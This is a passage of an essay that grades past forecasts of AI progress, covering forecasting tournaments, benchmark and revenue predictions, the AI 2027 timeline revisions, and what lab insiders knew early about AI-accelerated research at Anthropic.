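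Steinhardt, who worked across the bay from OpenAI and whose research group had helped create MATH and MMLU, was also surprised. In 2021 he had thought the forecasters' figures for MATH were too high, and wrote that his own range might not have included 50% by 2025. When his group released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond any model. Steinhardt believed that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse than the forecasters, although he had no written predictions to prove it. He also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record and an interest in AI, which had given only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50% by 2026.

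In July 2022, after this surprise, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for the following year. *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, his next report, put the MATH result at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, both close to the middle of what he had expected. The public forecasting site Metaculus did about as well or slightly better. Its forecasters live all over the world and had learned the same lesson from the same published result. The Hypermind forecasters were too low on MMLU again.

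### The 2022 tournament

The second contest was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. They made forecasts, argued in writing and revised them. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran it, closed the forecasts on October 31, 2022, a month before ChatGPT. Four of the questions that have since come due were about what AI would be able to do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability that each group assigned to what actually happened:

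| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did clearly better on all four, but they also gave each outcome less than a 50% chance. AI reached gold at the Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school mathematicians, in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 1-in-43 chance and the experts about 1 in 12.

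Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two prominent believers in rapid AI progress who both worked in Berkeley, were not much bolder. In early 2022, Christiano gave the same Olympiad milestone about an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Yudkowsky's forecast was the best of the four, but Christiano's was almost the same as the tournament experts'.

The four AI questions are also weaker evidence than they seem, because all of them depended on language models improving faster than expected. A forecaster who missed that would probably miss all four. Over the full set of 38 questions that had come due, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

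Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate in AI but less accurate in climate technology. The typical expert predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the typical superforecaster predicted $4.50. It cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

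### What San Francisco added

In these years, people who believed in scaling usually made better forecasts than people who treated each model's mistakes as permanent. They expected the next model to fix those mistakes, and it usually did. But their advantage was mostly in predicting the direction of progress. Hardly anyone predicted which abilities would appear or when, and believers in scaling were often surprised by how quickly models improved.

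There is little evidence in these forecasts that living in San Francisco helped people predict AI progress. Gwern and Kokotajlo wrote the two most-cited forecasts without working at a San Francisco lab, and both relied on public evidence. Steinhardt worked in the Bay Area and underestimated progress, as nearly everyone else did. The tournament's published results are grouped by expertise rather than by where forecasters lived, so they can't directly show whether location mattered.

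The best argument that San Francisco had insider knowledge is that OpenAI acted on the idea. Gwern thought in 2020 that Google Brain and DeepMind had the money, hardware and people to build GPT-3, but lacked "the courage of their convictions". Google Brain was also based in the Bay Area, so if Gwern was right, the belief was particular to OpenAI rather than shared across the region. OpenAI's staff could also make their prediction come true by building the model, which no outside forecaster could do.

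### Forecasts that people remember and forget

Most people who now discuss these forecasts know how they turned out, which changes what they remember. According to Gwern, many researchers found the GPT-3 paper disappointing at first, then half a year later said they had predicted it all along. Believers in short timelines can be just as generous to their own side. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* said of Kokotajlo's 2021 story that "He got it all right", then listed several things he got wrong.

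The philosopher Dan Williams, who is skeptical about imminent superintelligence, makes a more careful version of the argument in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026). He contrasts the superforecasters' 2.3% for Olympiad gold with how well Kokotajlo's story has held up. This compares the average of a large group with one man whom people remember because he did well. The experts as a group gave 8.6%, so a comparison between groups still favors those who knew more about AI, but by less. Luck can't explain all of Kokotajlo's success, though. If thousands of people had written a detailed five-year story in 2021, a few would have looked prophetic by chance, but very few people wrote one.

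Failed predictions from believers get less attention. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who lives in Toronto, told a conference in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously be better than them within five years. As Marcus pointed out in Nautilus, AI had not replaced a single radiologist by 2022. Kokotajlo told Collier that Dario Amodei and a few others at OpenAI and Anthropic had expected AGI to arrive by now. He considered them a small minority compared with the people who had dismissed AGI as science fiction. He may be right, but they were San Francisco insiders with even shorter timelines than his, and nobody has graded their forecasts line by line.

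Some of the best-informed forecasts are also missing because the forecasters had inside information. One participant in both Steinhardt's contest and the 2022 tournament later wrote that he skipped the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's score for months before the public did.

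## Forecasts made since GPT-4

Since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, people have published many more forecasts with numbers and dates, and the dates for a good share of them have passed. These forecasts cover what AI can do, how much revenue and investment it brings in, and how much it changes the rest of the economy, and the same person can be accurate about one of these and wrong about another.

Aschenbrenner made predictions of all three kinds in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). The table compares his main dated predictions, as quoted in AGI Friday's *Retrospective Book Review*, with events up to December 2026.

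| Prediction | Due | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI outpaces many college graduates | 2025 or 2026 | True of exams, disputed for work |
| AI beats PhDs at raw problem-solving | 2025 or 2026 | True in mathematics |
| AI earns big tech companies over $100 billion a year | 2025 or 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic reached that rate together in 2026; Anthropic alone was at about $65 billion in September |
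| Some companies are worth $10 trillion | 2025 or 2026 | Not in 2025, when Nvidia, the most valuable, peaked at about half that |
| Labs train models on a cluster costing over $100 billion | 2027 or 2028 | Not yet due |
| AI "remote workers" start to automate software engineering and other office jobs widely | 2027 or 2028 | Not yet due; well under way in software |
| AGI | 2027 | Not yet due |

This is a strong record for a book that many readers thought was crazy. Aschenbrenner's forecast about competition was less accurate. He expected open models (those anyone can download) to fall behind as the American labs stopped publishing their methods. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, put the best Chinese models, many of them open, only about seven months behind the American leaders in August 2026.

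Aschenbrenner's explanation for the progress has held up less well than his dates. He put great weight on ever-larger training runs, but in February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo guessed, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, that no leading company had done a much larger run than the one for GPT-4.5, a model released a year earlier. Jared Kaplan, who worked on the scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that most of that year's Claude models had used under 10²⁶ operations, which is less than about five times the public estimates for GPT-4. Most of the gains came from better algorithms and from what Aschenbrenner called unhobbling, such as training models to reason step by step. He had counted both in his forecast, so he can fairly claim credit, but they are the parts of his argument that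 outsiders find hardest to measure and extrapolate.

### Benchmarks and mathematics

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers where five AI benchmarks would stand at the end of the year. Most of the 421 people who answered had come through its newsletter or its posts on X, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The survey therefore tests people with San Francisco timelines, wherever they live. Epoch AI published the results:

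| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (a human expert's solution scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real problems in Python software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard math problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

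The median forecast was almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. Many participants had an easier task than these results suggest, because OpenAI announced its model o3 while the survey was open. FrontierMath scores immediately jumped to 24%, which accounted for more than half of the year's rise. About two-thirds of the forecasters answered after that, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Three of the AI Futures Project's staff finished in the top tenth, though staff could choose to keep their names off the leaderboard.

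The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a broader group, did worse. Todd, who co-founded the careers organization 80,000 Hours, sits on the panel, and his October 2026 review compares its forecasts with what happened. In the summer of 2025, he predicted that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was more bullish than most. It was at 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also forecast 23% by the end of 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming-contest problems. That was well above the average forecast for experts, superforecasters and the public, but AI reached 53% a year before that date.

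Most forecasters also expected that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human three hours. Todd reports that AI reached that level in April. His own forecast of six hours seemed on track in October. If he is right, AI should reach eight hours within months at recent rates of growth, but in the spring the median expert on the panel still expected that milestone in 2030.

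In January, Ajeya Cotra, a forecasting researcher who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon at a 50% success rate would be 24 hours by the end of 2026. This forecast may be impossible to check precisely because METR's tasks have become too easy for the best models, as *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explained. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 12 hours, but the plausible range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's staff were still reporting the same difficulty in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

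Forecasters were most wrong about mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers forecast when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. Their median forecast was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved the Millennium Prize Problem on the equations of fluid flow in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. He had estimated a 7% chance that AI would solve a famous open problem by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt was one of the few people who predicted it, in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

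Todd has long argued that AGI may come soon, and he chose which forecasts to review, so his selection could favor people who share his view. But he reports his own wrong forecasts, and a favorable selection can't easily explain why a thousand researchers' forecasts about mathematics were so far off.

### Revenue and investment

Believers in short timelines had no edge over reality when it came to money. Most of them guessed far too low.

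| Forecaster | What they forecast (annualized revenue) | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Cotra | The same | $17 billion | $30.4 billion |
| *AI 2027* | OpenAI, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| *AI 2027* | The largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
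| Todd | Frontier labs, end of 2026 | $225 billion | Probably too high |

Annualized revenue is one month's revenue times twelve. The survey's organizers had given participants an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion for the end of 2024, when the true figure was about $6.4 billion. Epoch AI found that the outdated figure explains only part of the error, since revenue grew almost fivefold and many participants expected it to double or triple. Even tripling from the correct figure gives $19.2 billion.

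Cotra finished third in the survey overall, but wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she "completely bombed" the revenue question. Her forecasts were too high on every benchmark except FrontierMath, while her revenue forecast was too low. The revenue error is the opposite of the one critics usually expect from AI enthusiasts, who are said to trust test scores and overestimate what customers will pay for.

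The July figure for OpenAI and Anthropic may be somewhat too high. Axios reported in October that OpenAI's annualized revenue was roughly $50 billion, about $20 billion less than people had thought. Anthropic was at $65 billion in September, so the two had still passed the superforecasters' number months early.

OpenAI's valuation kept up with the forecast in *AI 2027* less well than its revenue did. It reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than the leading company's valuation does in the scenario.

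### The wider economy

Skeptics have done best on the economy. Todd wrote in March 2025 that most of it would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while", and most forecasters agreed. As they expected, AI has had no large effect so far on total output or employment. Only one forecast in this category was too low. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%.

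Believers in short timelines have sometimes expected society to react faster than it did. The AI Digest's forecasters predicted that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did.

Cotra's other predictions for 2026 suggest why output has lagged behind test scores. She checked ten of them that August in Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026). AI was well ahead of her expectations in mathematics, and several systems had earned perfect scores at that summer's International Mathematical Olympiad. But she had found no clear case of an AI organizing a child's birthday party for 20 guests from start to finish, and a wedding for 100 was far out of reach. Planning a wedding requires negotiating with caterers and florists for months and noticing when something has gone wrong, while a proof is finished once a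 checker accepts it, and most paid work is somewhere between the two.

In early 2026, Epoch AI quoted the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's observation that models were becoming impressive at the rate believers in short timelines expect, but useful at the slower rate skeptics expect.

### Predictions by company leaders

Todd found company leaders only slightly too optimistic, and suggests as a rule of thumb that what they say will happen in six months will take six to 18 months.

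In March 2025, Dario Amodei said that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. AI had not reached 90% by that September, according to Intelligibberish's scorecard of industry predictions, *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026). A year later it had done so at his own company, according to a securities filing reported in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). That puts Amodei at the outer edge of Todd's range only if Anthropic's code is enough to count, which is a generous reading because he was talking about code in general and Anthropic's engineers use Claude more than almost anyone.

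Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and noticeably change what companies produce. In July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can book trips and fill in forms. Lifland and Kokotajlo note that agents of this kind struggled to attract users. Programming agents did much better. Anthropic's Claude Code was earning over $500 million a year by September 2025 and $2.5 billion by February 2026. Altman was therefore right about programming and early about other professions, though it is hard to call his forecast wrong because he wrote only that this "may" happen.

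Elon Musk's record is worse. In July 2020 he told the New York Times that AI would be vastly smarter than humans within five years. His later deadline, the end of 2025, has also passed, and he has since moved it to the end of 2026 or 2027. In October 2025 he also gave Grok 5, xAI's next model, a 10% chance of being AGI, according to Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026). That shouldn't be counted as a failed prediction, because he was saying that Grok 5 probably wouldn't be AGI.

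In 2025 Anthropic told the US government to expect "powerful AI", its term for systems that match Nobel laureates in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* praised the company for committing to a date but put the chance of the prediction coming true at about 6%. Redwood is an AI safety nonprofit in Berkeley, so this was a disagreement within the Bay Area.

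These leaders made bold predictions, but careful commentators often miss too. The annual State of AI Report ends with about ten predictions for the following year and publicly grades the previous set. Of the 69 it made from 2018 to 2025, 33 came fully true.

### Self-driving cars

Silicon Valley executives have confidently predicted in the past that self-driving cars would arrive sooner than they did. In September 2012, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. Google's test cars had already covered about 300,000 miles, so, unlike most people, he had seen the technology work. In 2016, John Zimmer, co-founder of San Francisco-based Lyft, predicted that self-driving cars would provide most of Lyft's rides within five years, and that private car ownership would all but end in major American cities by 2025. In 2019, Musk said Tesla would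 have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020.

Google's self-driving project, by then called Waymo, opened its driverless taxis to the general public around Phoenix in October 2020. Anyone in San Francisco could hail one starting in June 2024, 12 years after Brin spoke. Human drivers still provided nearly all of Lyft's rides in 2021, and Americans still own cars.

These forecasters correctly predicted where the technology was going but underestimated how long the last part would take. A car that handles 99% of situations can impress people in a demonstration but would be dangerous as a taxi, and engineers spent most of the following decade on the remaining 1%. People far from California made the same mistake. Ford, in Michigan, promised in 2016 to have cars without steering wheels in commercial service by 2021.

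The comparison with self-driving cars has limits. A driving error can kill someone, so companies and regulators had to wait for near perfection, while a programmer can run an AI's code, see it fail and ask again. The experts' errors in the 2010s were also nearly all too optimistic, whereas most AI forecasters since 2023 have underestimated the pace of progress. But AGI, by most definitions, must handle the awkward cases in every office job, and Brin and Zimmer were wrong about self-driving cars because they underestimated the awkward cases in driving.

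### The changing dates of "AI 2027"

The AI Futures Project publishes the most closely watched AGI forecasts. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes, month by month, a scenario in which AI automates its own research during 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The group considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI to arrive (the mode). Its median, the date by which it gave AGI an even chance of arriving, was later, because AGI could arrive much later than 2027 but not much earlier. Many readers nevertheless took the scenario as a prediction that AGI would arrive in 2027.

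Newspapers reported in the winter of 2025–26 that the group had pushed its date back from 2027 into the 2030s, but they were comparing the old mode with a new median. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives a history of the medians for the project's two main forecasters, Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

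| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Both men lengthened their timelines after publishing the scenario, Kokotajlo by roughly two and a half years and Lifland by three and a half. Kokotajlo said in August 2025 that he broadly agreed with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025), Greenblatt had written that 2025 could have brought a great leap in programming ability but had brought only somewhat faster progress than usual. Lifland cited errors in the group's forecasting model and an experiment by METR in which AI tools had slowed experienced programmers. A rebuilt model then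 gave even later dates.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reversed course in April 2026 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. They explained that new models had continued the fast growth in time horizons, which they now thought were doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half, and that Claude Code's revenue had risen sharply. They also gave a little weight to AI company researchers who kept telling them, in public and in private, that automated research was coming soon.

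In February they had also estimated that the world was moving at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario, *AI 2027*. The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that this figure relied on benchmarks and data center construction. The speedup that AI gives to AI research, which drives the scenario's plot, was at only 17% of the predicted level. Kokotajlo's side replied that revenue measures real usefulness and was ahead of the scenario. By August the estimate was 70–90%. The scenario's prediction that China's government would merge the country's AI projects into a single national effort had not come true.

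The August forecasts were only slightly shorter than April's, and the three forecasters still disagreed widely. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives their median dates for when a lab would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones: November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

Less than three months later, on November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

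Their main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers had unusual access to the company and estimated that its AI was improving about twice as fast as in the past, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. AP (2026) reported the main finding the same day. Lifland and colleagues converted METR's estimate into a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI, which put Anthropic five months ahead of the scenario on the measure where reality had lagged furthest behind.

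Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. The authors leaned toward thinking that the forecast had been too confident, rather than that something quite unlikely had happened. They looked for the flaw in their model but could not reach a firm conclusion. The new dates probably warrant caution too, since the same people produced them quickly and mostly from one report, whose authors stress their own uncertainty.

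In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists several other people who changed their forecasts, including Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also notes that many skeptics did not change theirs.

The group's history offers some evidence on why people hold short timelines. In 2021, Lifland's median was 2060, and he discounted the views of people in AI safety because he thought the field attracted believers. By mid-2024, his median was 2035. He can't fully remember why it had fallen by three years in the previous few months, but he thinks it was partly from "spending a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines". This was one of many revisions, and for most of the others he names a result that surprised him, such as the 2022 scores on the MATH test. Kokotajlo's median dropped from 2029 to 2027 when he joined OpenAI in late 2022. The change could reflect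 what he learned there, the people he met there, or the release of ChatGPT at the same time.

### Why a benchmark score can't date AGI

Of the AGI dates in this section, only Musk's early ones have passed, so people tend to judge the rest by how well the same forecasters predicted benchmark results. The AI Futures Project noted that the AI Digest's forecasters were about right in their benchmark predictions and gave a median forecast of 2030 for human-level AI, which would "naively" put the world on track for 2030.

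A result supports one theory over another only if the theories predicted different results. Suppose one person expects AGI in 2028 and another in 2045, but both expected FrontierMath scores to reach 40% by the end of 2025. If they do, the result doesn't favor either AGI forecast. Something like this happened in the survey, where forecasters with short and long timelines did about equally well. High scores are evidence against the view that AI would never achieve them, but much weaker evidence about how far a high-scoring system is from replacing an office worker.

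The gap between benchmark scores and performance on real work can be large. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, in September 2026, reported that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Two months later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested its successor and five other models on tasks from Epoch AI's own research. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, even though two of them had the highest scores on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

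Part of the reason is that benchmark designers need tasks a computer can grade, and labs can train models intensively on that kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's tasks, AI's time horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check, and two or three times shorter on tasks picked at random from the daily work of AI companies. The same model could therefore have a time horizon of a week or an hour, depending on the tasks, so a forecaster who extends the trend has to decide which kind of task to use for predicting AGI.

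## What people inside the labs know before others

Staff at a frontier lab can judge AI progress from more than public benchmarks. They can use unreleased models and watch how well a new model is learning while it trains. Many know roughly how much computing power their employer has ordered, and how much of their colleagues' work AI is doing. They also know which experiments failed, while outsiders mostly hear about the successes, so some of this private knowledge should make insiders' timelines longer.

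Access to inside information depends more on a person's employer than on their city. OpenAI and Anthropic are both in San Francisco, but an OpenAI engineer can't look up Anthropic's training results. A Google DeepMind researcher in London can see information about Google's models that people at OpenAI and Anthropic don't have.

### How long the lead lasts

In a few cases, it is possible to date both when insiders learned something and when the public did.

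| What insiders knew | When they knew it | When the public learned it | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| What GPT-4 could do | August 2022, when training ended | March 2023 | 7 months |
| What Claude Mythos Preview could do | March 2026 or earlier | April 2026 | Weeks, at least |
| AI might have doubled Anthropic's pace | August 2026 | November 2026 | About 3 months |
| How well GPT-3.5 predicted text | 2022 | November 2026 | About 4 years |
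| How much computing the 2026 Claude models took | During 2026 | December 2026 | Up to 11 months |

People inside the labs know about new models weeks to about seven months before others do, and their lead can be much longer for the data behind those models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of training loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) only in November 2026, and Anthropic followed in December. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that labs rarely share such data.

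Anthropic's August risk report shows how a careful public statement can still leave outsiders knowing less than insiders. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 15 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

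Public estimates of the computing power used to train Claude models were also typically too high, according to Kaplan. Anyone who believed them credited too much of the year's progress to larger training runs and too little to better algorithms. That error affects long-range forecasts, because progress that requires ever-larger training runs should slow when companies run short of money, chips or electricity. If smaller runs than outsiders assumed produced the same gains, those limits are further away. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

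### How much of the research AI does

The private data most relevant to short timelines is about AI doing AI research, because believers expect that to set off recursive self-improvement. Anthropic has published a good deal of this data in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September) and an October securities filing. The last two rows of the table below come from METR's assessment.

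| Period in 2026 | Measure at Anthropic | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| March | Research staff's median estimate of their output, compared with having no AI | 4 times |
| April to June | Code per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | 8 times |
| May | Share of new code that Claude wrote | Over 80% |
| July to September | Code per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | Over 45 times |
| August | Share of AI research and development that Claude led, under human supervision | 26%, up from under 1% in February |
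| September | Share of new code that Claude wrote | Over 90% |
| October | Staff's average estimate of how much faster AI made their own work | About 12 times |
| October | Rate at which the models were improving, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 times |

Between spring and summer, the amount of code per engineer rose more than fivefold. Nobody thinks research sped up nearly that much. Anthropic itself called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. The 26% figure depends on ratings of Claude's contribution by the company's own models, so it is in effect a self-assessment.

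Anthropic's controlled tests are easier to interpret. In one, a model must speed up the code that trains a small AI without breaking the code. Claude Opus 4 managed about a threefold speedup in May 2025 and Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Another test used the safety problem of getting a weak model to supervise a stronger one. After a week, two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, while a team of Claude agents closed 97%. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

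Anthropic says that choosing what to work on is the part of research Claude does worst. The company collected 129 cases where a researcher had gone down a wrong path and asked models what they would have done instead. Mythos Preview's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 64% of the time. This is a weak comparison with human judgment, because the human had chosen badly in every case and another Claude judged which choice was better.

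### Critics of the productivity figures

Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate how much research output rises when researchers produce eight times as much code. He assumed that they used to spend half their time coding and that AI speeds up nothing else. In a standard economic model, their output is then multiplied by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. The multiplier is between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI helps less with the code that matters most. Kwa's central guess was 2.5, though colleagues at METR disagreed with his modeling.

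Even 2.5 could be too high. In an earlier METR trial, programmers who could use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for their tasks. If Claude's code is similarly long, Kwa's estimate falls to about two. People also ask AI for things they would not have bothered to write by hand, such as a diagram of every task in a project. For the same reason, Redwood Research had guessed that AI might less than double engineers' productivity even when it writes 90% of the code.

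The staff polls have drawn more criticism. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what the exact question was and how long people had spent on it. METR (2026) had already objected to an earlier Anthropic staff survey because its sample was small, because of its framing, and because people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds up their work. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

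The obvious remedy is to repeat that trial with newer tools, but METR (2026) found that many programmers now refuse to take part if they might have to work without AI. Those who benefit most are probably the most likely to refuse, which would make the measured benefit too small. So the experiment that could best check the insiders' impressions no longer gives reliable results, and the errors could run in either direction.

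### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the best outside check so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague checked that person's work.

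The main evidence METR could publish was a version of Epoch AI's index that Anthropic calculates for its own models, including unreleased ones. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. That argument is much harder to make with the internal models included. An insider and an outsider looking at the same index in October could therefore reasonably have disagreed about whether progress was accelerating.

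The 1.9 figure is imprecise. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analyzing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other labs' models lowers the result to 1.4. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before late 2025, which would exaggerate the speedup afterward. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It was much less sure of its guess that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, and Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on AI's share.

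METR reported that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to avoid helping other developers go faster. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, which someone forecasting AGI would most want to see. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. Even with full access, METR's team was not unanimous, and both its researchers and Anthropic's thought much of the redacted evidence could support more than one interpretation.

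### What a head start adds to a forecast about 2030

Someone who can use next spring's model this fall has a big advantage in forecasting next summer's benchmark scores, but a much smaller one in forecasting 2030. An outsider will see the same model seven months later, and both people will still have to guess at years of further progress. Early access also can't explain why some lab leaders expect AGI more than 25 years sooner than the typical expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, unless it changes how fast those leaders think AI will improve after that model.

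Information about the pace of progress could shorten someone's AGI timeline. Suppose they think AGI is ten years away at 2025's rate of progress. If they learn that the rate has doubled and will stay doubled, their estimate falls to five years. If the rate will keep rising, the estimate is shorter still.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted assessment, argues that a doubling implies a much larger speedup in research labor. Part of AI progress comes from growth in training compute, which had not sped up, so Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, labor has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find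 as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises her rough estimate to ten times.

That is close to the 12-fold speedup that staff reported in October, but the match is weak support. The staff figure came from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji, and Cotra says the true number could be much higher or lower than ten. She also calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. The main open question is whether it will compound. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding won't reassure people who fear a fast takeoff, but it is little evidence about 2029.

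The timing of this evidence weakens the idea that inside information produced San Francisco's short timelines. Before February 2025, Claude wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's new code. In June 2024, Aschenbrenner had already forecast AGI by 2027, and some people at the labs had held short timelines for years. They can't have based their views on automated research that had barely begun, though the new data gives them a better reason to keep those views. They may have learned other things early, such as how good GPT-4 was.

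### How the knowledge gets out

After METR published its assessment, some outsiders moved toward the insiders' view, as they should have if insiders had useful information. The AI Futures Project's forecasters shortened their timelines within a week. Mowshowitz thought people should have moved sooner, because lab staff had been "shouting from the rooftops" about what they were seeing. Hundreds of them had signed Pacing the Frontier in July, and six weeks before METR's assessment, Anthropic had published an estimate that AI was speeding up the company's progress at least 1.5-fold. But outsiders had good reason to discount claims from people with shares in the labs, and METR's judgment was easier to trust.

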